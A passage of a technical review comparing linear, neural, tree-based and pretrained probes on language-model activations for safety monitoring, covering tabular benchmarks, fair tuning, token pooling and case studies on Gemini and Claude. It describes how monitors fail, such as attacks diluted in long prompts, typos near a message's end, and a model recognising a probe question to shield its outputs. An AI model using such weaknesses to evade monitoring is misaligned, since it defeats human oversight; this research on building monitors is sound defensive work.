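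Only four of those 51 tables have fewer than 1,000 rows, so the result could depend on size. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, measured how error falls as rows are added. In Ding's study, 127 graduate students trained six families of models on nested fractions of 18 tables, from 1% of the training data to all of it. Ding then fitted the curve

error = aN^(−b) + c

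where N is the number of training rows and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. On a table of online shoppers, the fitted curves reach an AUROC of 0.85 at 109 rows for a random forest, 148 for boosting and 518 for logistic regression. On a bank's marketing records the figures are 276, 383 and 564. On both tables, the curve for logistic regression is already behind at the smallest training size, which is about 100 rows for the shoppers and 360 for the bank.

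The curves cross on a table of 303 heart patients. Logistic regression reaches the target with 33 rows and boosting with 36, and boosting is ahead from about 40 rows on, though fits to so few patients are rough. But on a table of employees leaving their jobs, neither tree ensemble's curve ever reaches 0.85, while logistic regression would need about 7,400 rows, five times as many as the table has. Ding used the same default settings at every size, so a well-tuned penalty might have kept the linear models ahead for longer. The shopper table also has only 17 columns, so even 100 rows give about six per column. A probe on a 4,096-entry activation would need about 24,000 labels for the same ratio.

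*MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, none of them linear, on 196 tables. On the 62 tables with fewer than 1,000 rows, most models performed about equally well. FT-Transformer, an attention network far more complex than an MLP, had the lowest average error. It averaged 0.278 and the plain MLP 0.370, on a scale where 0 is the best model's error and 1 is the worst's. Having few rows therefore does not always favour the simpler of two networks.

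The type of column can matter more than the number of rows. BeyondArena includes a table of 32,769 requests for access to company systems, with nine columns that are all categorical. Without tuning, logistic regression had an error (1 minus AUROC) of 0.149, against 0.153 for RealMLP, 0.166 for XGBoost and 0.172 for a random forest. CatBoost, which specialises in categorical data, reached 0.120. A linear model can give each category its own weight, and here those weights probably capture most of the signal.

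### Clinical prediction

Results from medicine look more favourable to logistic regression. Clinical researchers often measure dataset size in events per variable, the number of patients with the rarer outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, enlarged three patient datasets by copying patients and simulated outcomes from several underlying models. They then trained five methods on increasingly large samples. Logistic regression reached a stable AUROC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, support vector machines and neural networks were still unstable at more than 200, and still performed much better on the training data than on new patients.

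This is good evidence that flexible models need more data before their performance stabilises, but it doesn't show that they are less accurate at a given sample size. A random forest nearly memorises its training rows, so it will perform much better on training data than on test data even when it predicts new patients well.

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons of the two methods' accuracy from 71 studies, with a median of 1,250 patients and 8 events per predictor. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning led by 0.34 on the logit scale, roughly the difference between AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of flexible models may therefore have come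 from poor validation.

These findings conflict with the benchmarks less than they first seem to. Logistic regression and LightGBM performed almost equally well on McElfresh and colleagues' small tables, the largest of which were about the size of the median clinical study. Doctors also choose predictors they already expect to raise or lower risk steadily, which suits a linear model. Many of the flexible models in the review were single trees or older networks rather than well-tuned boosted trees.

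### A network that brings its own prior

The strongest evidence that a small dataset doesn't always call for a simple model comes from TabPFN, a neural network developed by Prior Labs. The developers train it once, on synthetic tables. A user then gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to classify, and it outputs predictions without further training. The synthetic tables act as a statistical prior because they determine which patterns the network uses when several fit the labelled rows.

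The first version of TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and was the best of 19 algorithms on McElfresh and colleagues' small tables. Version 2 clearly led on the 33 TabArena tables it could handle, which had at most 10,000 training rows. *Beyond IID* compares three newer pretrained models with eight conventional ones, including logistic regression, and finds the pretrained ones ahead on tiny and small tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the current version takes up to a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Competitors are close behind or ahead on parts of that benchmark. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that by November 2026 another pretrained model, Kumo-Tabular, led on the 103 tables with random splits.

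TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, about 54,000 times as many as a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation. It can still work with a few hundred rows because the user fits none of those parameters to the new table.

Pretrained models have had more trouble with grouped data, where the test rows come from a hospital or country absent from the training set. In *Beyond IID*, the only table properties that significantly predicted a worse rank for the best pretrained model were grouped splits and more than 100,000 training rows. TabPFN-3.5 has since caught up with the best conventional models on grouped tables below that size.

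The tabular evidence therefore doesn't support the rule that datasets with few rows call for a linear model. Tree ensembles usually beat linear models, often from a few hundred rows, and a very large network can beat both on the smallest tables because it was pretrained on other data. A good prior helps most when labels are scarce, and linearity is a rather crude prior for raw tables.

### Whether the evidence transfers to activations

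Activations behave only partly like the columns of a table, so these benchmarks also don't establish that a safety probe should be a boosted tree or a TabPFN.

Trees depend on each column meaning something by itself. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed that property by rotating the tables at random, which turns every column into a weighted mixture of all the original ones. A rotation loses no information, but a tree can no longer find a patient's age in a single column. The networks had lost to the trees on the original tables, but they won on the rotated ones. If models store concepts as directions that involve many entries, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, then activations resemble the rotated tables more than the originals. Trees may therefore lose most of their advantage on activations, although only direct tests of methods such as XGBoost can confirm this.

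Rotation invariance can also hurt linear probes. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem by Andrew Ng about learning methods whose results don't change when the data are rotated. In the worst case, the number of examples such a method needs grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant columns. Ridge logistic regression and standard MLPs both belong to this class. Neither can easily ignore thousands of useless entries, which is another reason to reduce the dimension or tune the penalty carefully before considering hidden layers.

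A more important difference is that the columns of a table are raw measurements. If risk depends on a combination of age and blood pressure, the readout has to learn that combination from the labels. A language model's activations already contain many combinations of its input, which the model learned to compute from far more text than any safety team could label. The model's own last step is also linear, multiplying the final activation by a matrix to score each possible next token. A linear probe is thus a new last layer on a deep network. The closest tabular equivalent is a linear model on top of a pretrained encoder, and logistic regression's low ranking on raw columns is weak evidence of how that would perform.

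A linear probe and TabPFN succeed with few labels for similar reasons, since both rely on a large network already trained on other data. TabPFN's prior concerns how labels depend on columns, while the language model's prior is in the columns themselves. The language model's prior helps only if the model has computed the concept in question. If it has computed only the simpler features that make up the concept, the readout has to combine them itself, as it would on a raw table.

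Simple features sometimes work better than features built by a network. BeyondArena represents each text column by the first 32 numbers of an embedding from Qwen3, a language model. For columns of long text, linear and tree models generally did better with 32 numbers derived from word counts. The full embedding has 4,096 numbers, so it may have done worse only because it was cut to 32.

Activation datasets also differ from benchmark tables in their ratio of columns to rows. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded tables with more than one column per ten rows, so a dataset of 4,096-entry activations would need 40,960 labeled examples to qualify. Under the clinical guideline of 20 events per variable, it would need about 82,000 positive examples. Probes work with far fewer because their effective dimension is much lower than 4,096. The nearest tabular equivalents are gene-expression tables, which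 can also have far more columns than rows and whose columns, like those of activations, are all of the same kind. One such table in BeyondArena has 187 patients and 22,215 columns. But BeyondArena has only nine randomly split tables that are both tiny and more than 100 columns wide, which is too few to settle how complex a probe should be.

TabPFN itself may still be worth trying as a readout. Its 6,000-column limit is enough for the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but activations from the largest Llama 3 model would need compressing first. Prior Labs has also tested TabPFN-3.5 on tables that include embeddings of text or images, each reduced to 30 principal components, and it beat all the earlier published methods. Those tables also contain ordinary columns, so the result only suggests that TabPFN would work on activations. Prior Labs tuned the synthetic training data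 towards wide tables, grouped rows and categories with many values. Activations are wide and often grouped, but they contain no categories, and nobody designed the synthetic data for them. Compute need not be an obstacle for a monitor, since Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that converts the fitted model into a small MLP or tree ensemble that keeps most of its accuracy.

The benchmarks' lessons about method can be applied to readouts more safely than their model rankings, because the lessons don't depend on what the columns contain. One such lesson is that related examples, such as transcripts from the same scenario, should stay on the same side of a train-test split. *Beyond IID* describes an experiment on a table of musk molecules in which several rows belong to the same molecule. When a random split put rows from one molecule into both the training and test sets, almost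 every model had an error near zero. Keeping each molecule on one side made the task hard and changed the ranking of the models.

On tables with fewer than 500 training rows, *Beyond IID* compares tuning a model's settings with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation against tuning them with a single round of eight-fold cross-validation. The repeated version gave better test results for all four models, which ranged from a linear model to RealMLP, and RealMLP gained the most. Noisy validation scores hurt flexible models most, so someone who compares a linear probe with an MLP on 300 transcripts should repeat the cross-validation for both before concluding that the MLP is worse.

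## Comparing linear and neural probes on a single activation vector

Several research teams have compared linear and neural readouts on activations. In most of these comparisons, every readout receives the same input, either one token's activation or the average activation over a text.

### Five readouts on 113 tasks

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some are as easy as spotting spam, while others ask whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task they ran Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer Google model, took the last token's activation at layer 20 and trained five kinds of readout on it:

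- logistic regression with a ridge penalty
- PCA followed by logistic regression without a penalty, on up to 100 components
- nearest neighbours
- XGBoost
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC. The experiments with rotated tables suggested that the advantage boosted trees have on tabular data would not carry over to activations, and it does not seem to.

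The margins must often have been tiny, though. Logistic regression scored at least 0.99 on nearly half of a sample of the tasks, which left an MLP almost no room to improve. Logistic regression scored only 0.70 on common-sense claims and 0.72 on hate speech. These harder tasks would be a better test of how much a hidden layer helps, but the paper doesn't list the MLP's scores on them.

The results at small training sizes are even weaker evidence for comparing linear and neural readouts. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one with the best validation score and uses it on the test set. They report only the winner's test score, not separate scores for the MLP and logistic regression. With more than 128 examples, they held back a fifth of the data for validation. With 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12 they held out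 two examples at a time. With two or three examples, they could only compare scores on the training data. At the smallest sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score, so they picked the winner by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

The study mainly tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that re-express an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear but is trained without task labels, so it might have provided a nonlinear readout without having to learn the nonlinear part from labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then tested whether adding these SAE probes to the practitioner's existing options improved results. In the standard setting, an SAE probe was selected on validation data for 14 of the 113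 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any training size or at any of 19 class ratios between 5% and 95% positive.

To test the effect of label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. This corrupts the validation labels too, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. Logistic regression did better on average.

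A very simple readout may have an advantage when the wrong labels come from human labellers, whose mistakes are less random than flipped labels. One of the 113 datasets, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of its labels. On those disputed sentences, a classifier using a single SAE feature matched the vote most often, followed by a 128-feature probe and then logistic regression on the full activation. A readout with one input probably can't learn the labellers' mistakes. Over all the sentences, however, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

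The first version of this research was more favorable to SAEs. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had announced on the forum LessWrong that SAE probing was good for "absolutely something", but they changed the title after further tests showed that plain logistic regression worked as well, even in the case studies that had excited them most.

### When an MLP does better

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) compares logistic regression with a small MLP on two datasets of very different sizes. It scores both probes with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all classes.

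The smaller dataset has 565 wrong answers to maths questions, each labelled with one of 23 misconceptions. Logistic regression matched or beat the MLP in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered six models and two prompts. The larger dataset has 15,384 examples labelled with 25 mathematical concepts, and the MLP won all 12 comparisons on it, by 0.007 to 0.032. This reversal would be consistent with the MLP needing more data to overtake the linear probe, but the tasks differ as well as the sizes. The larger dataset also has only 3,846 distinct questions, each repeated with four wrong answers under the same label. Kavuri and colleagues fixed the ridge penalty in advance, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

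*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports similar small gains in probes for the truth of medical statements. An MLP raised the mean AUROC from 0.741 to 0.763 across four models and four writing styles.

Whether a linear or neural probe performs better can depend on the metric. *MedProb* (2026) compares the two on questions about medical images. For the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, an MLP had slightly higher accuracy than a linear probe (81.6% vs. 81.4%) but much lower macro-F1 (71.3% vs. 82.3%). Macro-F1 weights rare answers as heavily as common ones, so the MLP was probably worse on the rare ones. That weakness would matter in a monitor, where the rare class is usually the important one to detect.

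Whether an MLP outperforms a linear probe also depends on the layer. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) uses both to read spatial relations from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The MLP extracted more than logistic regression from the early layers, but this advantage disappeared by layer 10. Early activations are still close to the individual words, so the probe has to combine them. On plain word counts, the MLP did worse than logistic regression.

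More elaborate designs don't necessarily do better. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for ridge logistic regression on hallucination detection. Eleven alternatives, some combining several layers, scored between 0.680 and 0.890. Only the paper's own method scored higher, at 0.954.

### Adding nonlinear terms one at a time

A builder need not choose between a linear probe and an MLP in one step. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start from a linear probe and extend it to a polynomial. Cut off at degree n, its score for an activation x is

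sₙ(x) = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to n and r from 1 to R. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ a learned weight. With n = 1 only the linear probe remains. The quadratic terms can solve the earlier truthfulness example, where p records whether a reply agrees with the user and q whether the user's claim is true: (p + q)² equals 4 when the reply is truthful and 0 when it isn't.

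Writing each term as a power of a projection keeps the parameter count manageable. If d = 4,096, an unrestricted quadratic term needs about 8.4 million weights, one for each pair of entries. With R = 64, a term of any degree needs 64 directions and 64 weights, or 262,208 parameters in total.

Training proceeds by degree:

1. Fit b and w as an ordinary logistic regression, then freeze them.
2. Add the quadratic terms and train only their parameters, so that the combined score predicts the labels as well as possible. Freeze these too.
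3. Repeat for the third degree and above, and stop when validation performance stops improving.

The larger probe therefore still contains the original linear probe. A monitor can compute the linear score first, then add the higher-order terms only when the result is uncertain. Oldfield and colleagues found that this often performed about as well as the full polynomial, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt on average than the linear probe.

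They tested the method on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. It has 1,700 test prompts and about 86,800 training prompts, a fifth of which they held back for validation. The input to every readout was the average activation over the prompt. The polynomials went up to degree 5 with R = 64. The scores below are mean F1 over five random seeds, in per cent.

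| Model | Linear, validation | MLP, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.31 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.57 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 97.37 | 98.21 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.12 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 points, even with about 69,000 training prompts. The test set is also small for measuring such differences. At an accuracy near 88%, 1,700 prompts give a standard error of about 0.8 points, and retraining with new seeds doesn't reduce it.

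The validation results overstate the MLP's advantage. Its average lead over the linear probe was 1.3 points on validation data, which came from the same source as the training data, but only 0.5 points on the test set. With Qwen3-30B, a validation lead of 1.8 points disappeared on the test set. All the readouts scored 9 to 14 points lower on the test set than on validation data, a drop much larger than the difference between any two of them.

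These results do not show how polynomials perform when trained on a few hundred labels. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, but they expect both polynomials and MLPs to need stronger regularisation on them.

### A clear win for the linear probe, with unequal tuning

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The probe has to detect whether the latest tool result contains such an instruction, using a single activation taken just before the agent responds.

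For Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues trained probes on 32,165 such moments and tested them on 31,207 others, whose attacks, instructions and environments were absent from training. At four layers, they compared a linear probe with an MLP and a residual MLP, whose layers add their output to their input. AUROC ranged from 0.948 to 0.972 for the linear probe and from 0.892 to 0.947 for the MLP. The residual MLP averaged 0.897, compared with 0.964 for the linear probe.

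All three designs used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training epochs (passes through the data), but Dong and colleagues searched for good settings only for the linear probe. They tried 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the probe's mean AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.970. A bad choice could therefore lower its AUROC by 0.05, which is most of its lead over the residual MLP. The chosen learning rate was among the best for the linear probe but may not have been for the other two designs. Dong and colleagues also scored the search on the same held-out data as the comparison.

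Training for ten epochs without early stopping may have hurt the neural probes in particular. Longer training can hurt even a linear probe. On Kimi-K3, a much larger model, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 after one epoch to 0.953 after ten.

The 32,165 training examples also come from only eight combinations of attack, instructions and environment, so a flexible probe has plenty of data to learn the peculiarities of those eight. The linear probe's win is good evidence that it detects unfamiliar attacks better than an MLP when both use default settings, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned MLP.

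### Why small validation sets penalise flexible methods

Trying the same number of settings for each readout may not tune them equally well. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten for each. For logistic regression, ten penalties spread between extremes cover the range well. The MLP's depth, width, learning rate and weight decay allow 225 combinations, and ten random draws can easily miss the good ones. Trying all 225 would avoid missing them but creates another problem when there are few labels.

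Suppose an MLP has ten possible settings. One has a true accuracy of 86%, and the other nine have a true accuracy of 80%. A linear probe has a true accuracy of 83% whatever its penalty. With 1,000 validation examples, the builder almost always finds the 86% setting, which makes the MLP three points more accurate than the linear probe.

With 30 validation examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about seven points. If the errors are independent, the good setting has the highest measured accuracy only about 30% of the time. The chosen MLP's true accuracy then averages 80 + 0.30 × 6 = 81.8%, which is lower than the linear probe's, even though a better MLP was available.

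The same noise also makes the MLP look better than it is. The highest of its ten validation scores averages about 92% because luck inflates the top score. If the linear probe's ten versions make nearly identical predictions, its highest score stays around 83%. Someone who compares these two scores will choose the MLP, even though it does slightly worse on new data. In practice, both effects are smaller than in this calculation because every setting is scored on the same validation examples, so the errors are partly shared. Both effects still grow with the number of settings and shrink with the number of validation examples.

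### Running a fair comparison

Nested cross-validation keeps this luck out of the final scores. It suits small datasets because every example serves for testing once, though never for a readout that has already used it. For a linear probe and an MLP, the procedure could be:

1. Give both readouts the same activations. If each may use its own best layer, treat the layer as one more setting to tune. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, choosing one layer per probe on validation data and keeping it for every test set.
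2. Divide the examples into five outer folds, with related examples in the same fold. Set one aside for testing.
3. Divide the remaining four fifths into five inner folds, and use them to cross-validate ten settings of each readout. Any rescaling, dimension reduction or early stopping must also happen without the data that will score the result.
4. Refit each readout's best setting on the whole four fifths. Use at least three random seeds for the MLP and average their test scores. Keeping only the best seed would be another form of tuning.
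5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds as the test set.

This takes 50 inner fits and three final fits per outer fold, or 265 in total for the MLP. Small probes train quickly, so the number of fits is rarely an obstacle. The search should cover learning rate and weight decay for the MLP and the penalty for the linear probe. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the builder should widen the range.

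The final step is to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two readouts' scores. Separate intervals for each score are a poor substitute. In the medical study, the separate 95% intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions, which the paper presents as a sign that a linear direction is nearly sufficient. But if both scores have a standard error s, their intervals overlap until the gap between the scores reaches 3.9s. The readouts are tested on the same examples, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap reaches 1.24s. Some of the MLP's gains in that study might therefore have been significant in a paired test.

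The builder can compute a paired interval on a fixed test set by drawing test examples at random with replacement, recalculating the difference in AUROC between the two probes, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the examples come in groups, such as transcripts from one scenario, the builder should draw whole groups. With cross-validation, the scores from different folds are not independent, because any two training sets overlap. A common correction by Nadeau and Bengio multiplies the standard error by 1.5 for five folds.

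Tuning probes equally for each network being compared can eliminate even a large apparent gain. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) tests whether further training improves networks that analyse brain recordings. With a fixed probe and one seed, the gain for one network reached about 0.21 AUROC. The large gain disappeared after a search over 30 probe configurations for every version of the network, with three seeds, though a smaller benefit remained possible.

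### Getting more from the same labels

When there are too few labels to train a neural readout, the builder can instead append a question to each text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and train a linear probe on the language model's activation just before it would answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, and wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

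Prompted probing needed the fewest labels overall, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to gather relevant information from the whole text into its last activation. The model then does the nonlinear computation that an MLP would otherwise have to learn from the labels.

The model's own yes-or-no answer was a strong baseline and needs no labels. Probes could beat it with enough training data, most clearly at detecting wrong factual answers. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the model's answers and tended to make them worse on the moderation tasks.

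Prompted probing loses much of a probe's compute savings, because the model has to process the text again with the question attached. If the question comes at the end, several monitors can share most of that computation. The question also creates a safety risk, because a model disposed to protect its own bad outputs could recognise it and respond to it. A probe on the original activations gives the model no such cue.

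SAE features were the other way to reduce the number of labels needed. Tillman and Mossing trained a dictionary of about 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens, without labels for any of the four tasks, then fitted a logistic regression to the 1,000 most useful features. Unlike the SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues, this beat a plain last-token probe on most tasks, but the improvement depended on taking each feature's maximum over all the tokens. Combining SAE features with prompted probing added little further benefit.

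Tillman and Mossing did not compare any of these methods with fine-tuning a separate model as the monitor. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence. A team with that many labels may not need to read activations for these tasks.

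## Choosing how to combine evidence across tokens and layers

A monitor has to score whole conversations, and a harmful request may take up only ten tokens of a million-token prompt. Linear and MLP probes often perform similarly on a single activation vector, but a builder can also add complexity by using a more elaborate pooling rule or by including more tokens and layers. Several recent studies include comparisons that change only one of these factors, so they can be used to test where added complexity helps most.

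### Five pooling rules

Suppose a text has T tokens and the readout gives token t the score sₜ. Five common rules turn these scores into a single score S:

- The mean is S = (1/T) Σ sₜ.
- The exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running score mₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0, and S is the highest value that mₜ reaches. With α = 0.5, each token counts half as much as the one after it.
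- Attention is a weighted average, S = Σ aₜsₜ, with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ). Here xₜ is the token's activation and q is a learned vector. Many attention probes add up several such averages, called heads, each with its own q and its own scores.
- The hard maximum is S = max sₜ.
- A rolling window takes the average of every run of w neighbouring tokens, and S is the highest of these averages.

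Take a text in which one harmful token scores 10 and the other 999 tokens score −1. The mean is −0.989, which is almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless text, while the maximum is 10. The other rules fall in between, and their results depend on how long the harmful passage and the text are:

| Rule | 1 harmful token in 1,000 | 10 in a row in 1,000 | 10 in a row in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
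| Mean | −0.99 | −0.89 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 0.42 | 5.60 | −0.98 |
| Rolling window, w = 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.50 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The attention row uses an assumed gap of 5 in q·x between harmful tokens and the rest, which gives each harmful token about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. That is plenty in a text of 1,000 tokens but far too little in a text of a million. For the same harmful tokens to keep their share of the weight in a text 1,000 times as long, the gap would have to grow by 6.9, since e^6.9 is about 1,000. Training on short texts does not push a probe to learn such a large gap.

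Taking the maximum score doesn't dilute the signal, but it gives a long harmless text more chances to set off a false alarm. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the alarm threshold is 3. Each token then has a probability of about 0.00003 of exceeding the threshold. If the tokens are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets off an alarm 3% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens does so 96% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate at 1%, the threshold would have to be 3.3 for texts of 1,000 tokens and 4.6 for texts of a million, so a threshold chosen on short texts is too low for long ones.

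A rolling window reduces this problem. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the threshold of 3 is almost 13 standard deviations above the mean. The benefit is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so their errors are correlated. The window also weakens a signal confined to a single token, as the table shows.

### Long prompts in the Gemini study

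Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with their probes for detecting cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Some of the test prompts were very long, with a harmful or harmless request placed before, after or between large amounts of open-source code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They chose each probe's threshold using data that contained no long prompts.

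| Readout | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Attention in a rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
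| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. A probe can therefore miss nearly every long attack and still have an error of only 6.18%.

The attention and maximum probes apply a small MLP to each activation before pooling, so the gap between 6.18% and the rolling attention probe's 2.64% reflects changes in both the function and the pooling. Two narrower comparisons isolate the effect of pooling. The EMA probe reuses the weights of the mean-pooled linear probe and changes only how it combines the scores at test time. This reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 2%, but it also raised false alarms on long prompts to 14% and flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The plain and rolling attention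 probes both use the MLP, but the rolling probe limits attention to windows of ten tokens. This reduced misses from 88% to 3% and added only about one percentage point of false alarms on long prompts.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the plain attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. This suggests that its weakness on long prompts comes from dilution, not from a tendency to raise too many alarms, as they describe it.

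Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but costs 22 times as much. For a model with d = 4,096, a prompt of a million tokens produces about four billion numbers at a single layer. A full dataset of such prompts doesn't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the activations have to be moved in and out throughout training. The rolling attention probe, trained only on short texts, came within 0.3 percentage points of the error achieved by training on long prompts.

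An automated search found a similar design. Kramár and colleagues gave a plain attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. After about 2,500 attempts, its best design took the maximum and minimum of its features over all tokens and reached a test error of 2.53%. The search received feedback from some long prompts, although none of the probes were trained on them.

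The linear baseline is probably weaker than it should be. On a set of public tasks, a linear probe trained with the same code had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the logistic regression in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Better weights might lower the 6.18% error, but they would hardly help when the probe averages a short request with 900,000 other tokens. On the same public tasks, where training and test texts come from the same source, plain attention did slightly better than the rolling version. The rolling window helps mainly when deployment texts are much longer than training texts.

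### How much the random seed matters

Training a neural probe starts from random weights, and different starting points, or seeds, can lead to different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. Their test errors show how much depends on this choice:

| Readout | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed in hindsight |
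|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, EMA | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Maximum | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Attention in a rolling window | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The mean-pooled linear probe barely varies across seeds, as expected, because its training problem has no separate local optima where different seeds could end up. Its EMA version varies much more, even though its weights come from the same kind of training. A rule that takes a maximum at the end depends on a few extreme tokens, so small differences in the weights can change which texts it flags.

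Choosing the seed on validation data lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, with a median of 0.3. The choice of design affected error far more. For several designs, the seed chosen on validation data did much worse than the best seed, and a team with only a few dozen validation examples would presumably choose less well. Stability is a good reason to prefer the rolling window. Kramár and colleagues passed over a variant with a slightly lower error of 2.50% because its results were much less certain. When they resampled the seeds, the rolling attention probe beat plain attention more than 99% of the time but beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time, so the top designs are practically tied.

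### The same weights with different pooling at Anthropic

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested the EMA rule on Claude models in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. They then compared the probes with separate classifiers of various sizes, mainly at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

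With mean pooling, the linear probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which needs about 0.6% of the main model's computation. With the same weights and the EMA rule, it performed between the classifiers that need 2% and 9%. A third probe used prompted probing, with a question about whether the prompt was harmful. It did about as well as the EMA probe but needed more computation.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained the main model's last layer as a classifier, which is a much more expressive readout than a linear probe. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25% of the main model's computation. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. A transformer layer contains its own attention mechanism, so retraining it changes how evidence is pooled across tokens as well as the function applied to that evidence. The gain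 from retraining the last layer therefore can't be credited to a better function alone.

### A capacity control with typing errors

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) compared probe functions and pooling rules on prompts with typos. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 examples. A typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the disturbance falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to typos near the end of a message.

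To test this, David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end. In a separate test, they put a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Readout | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
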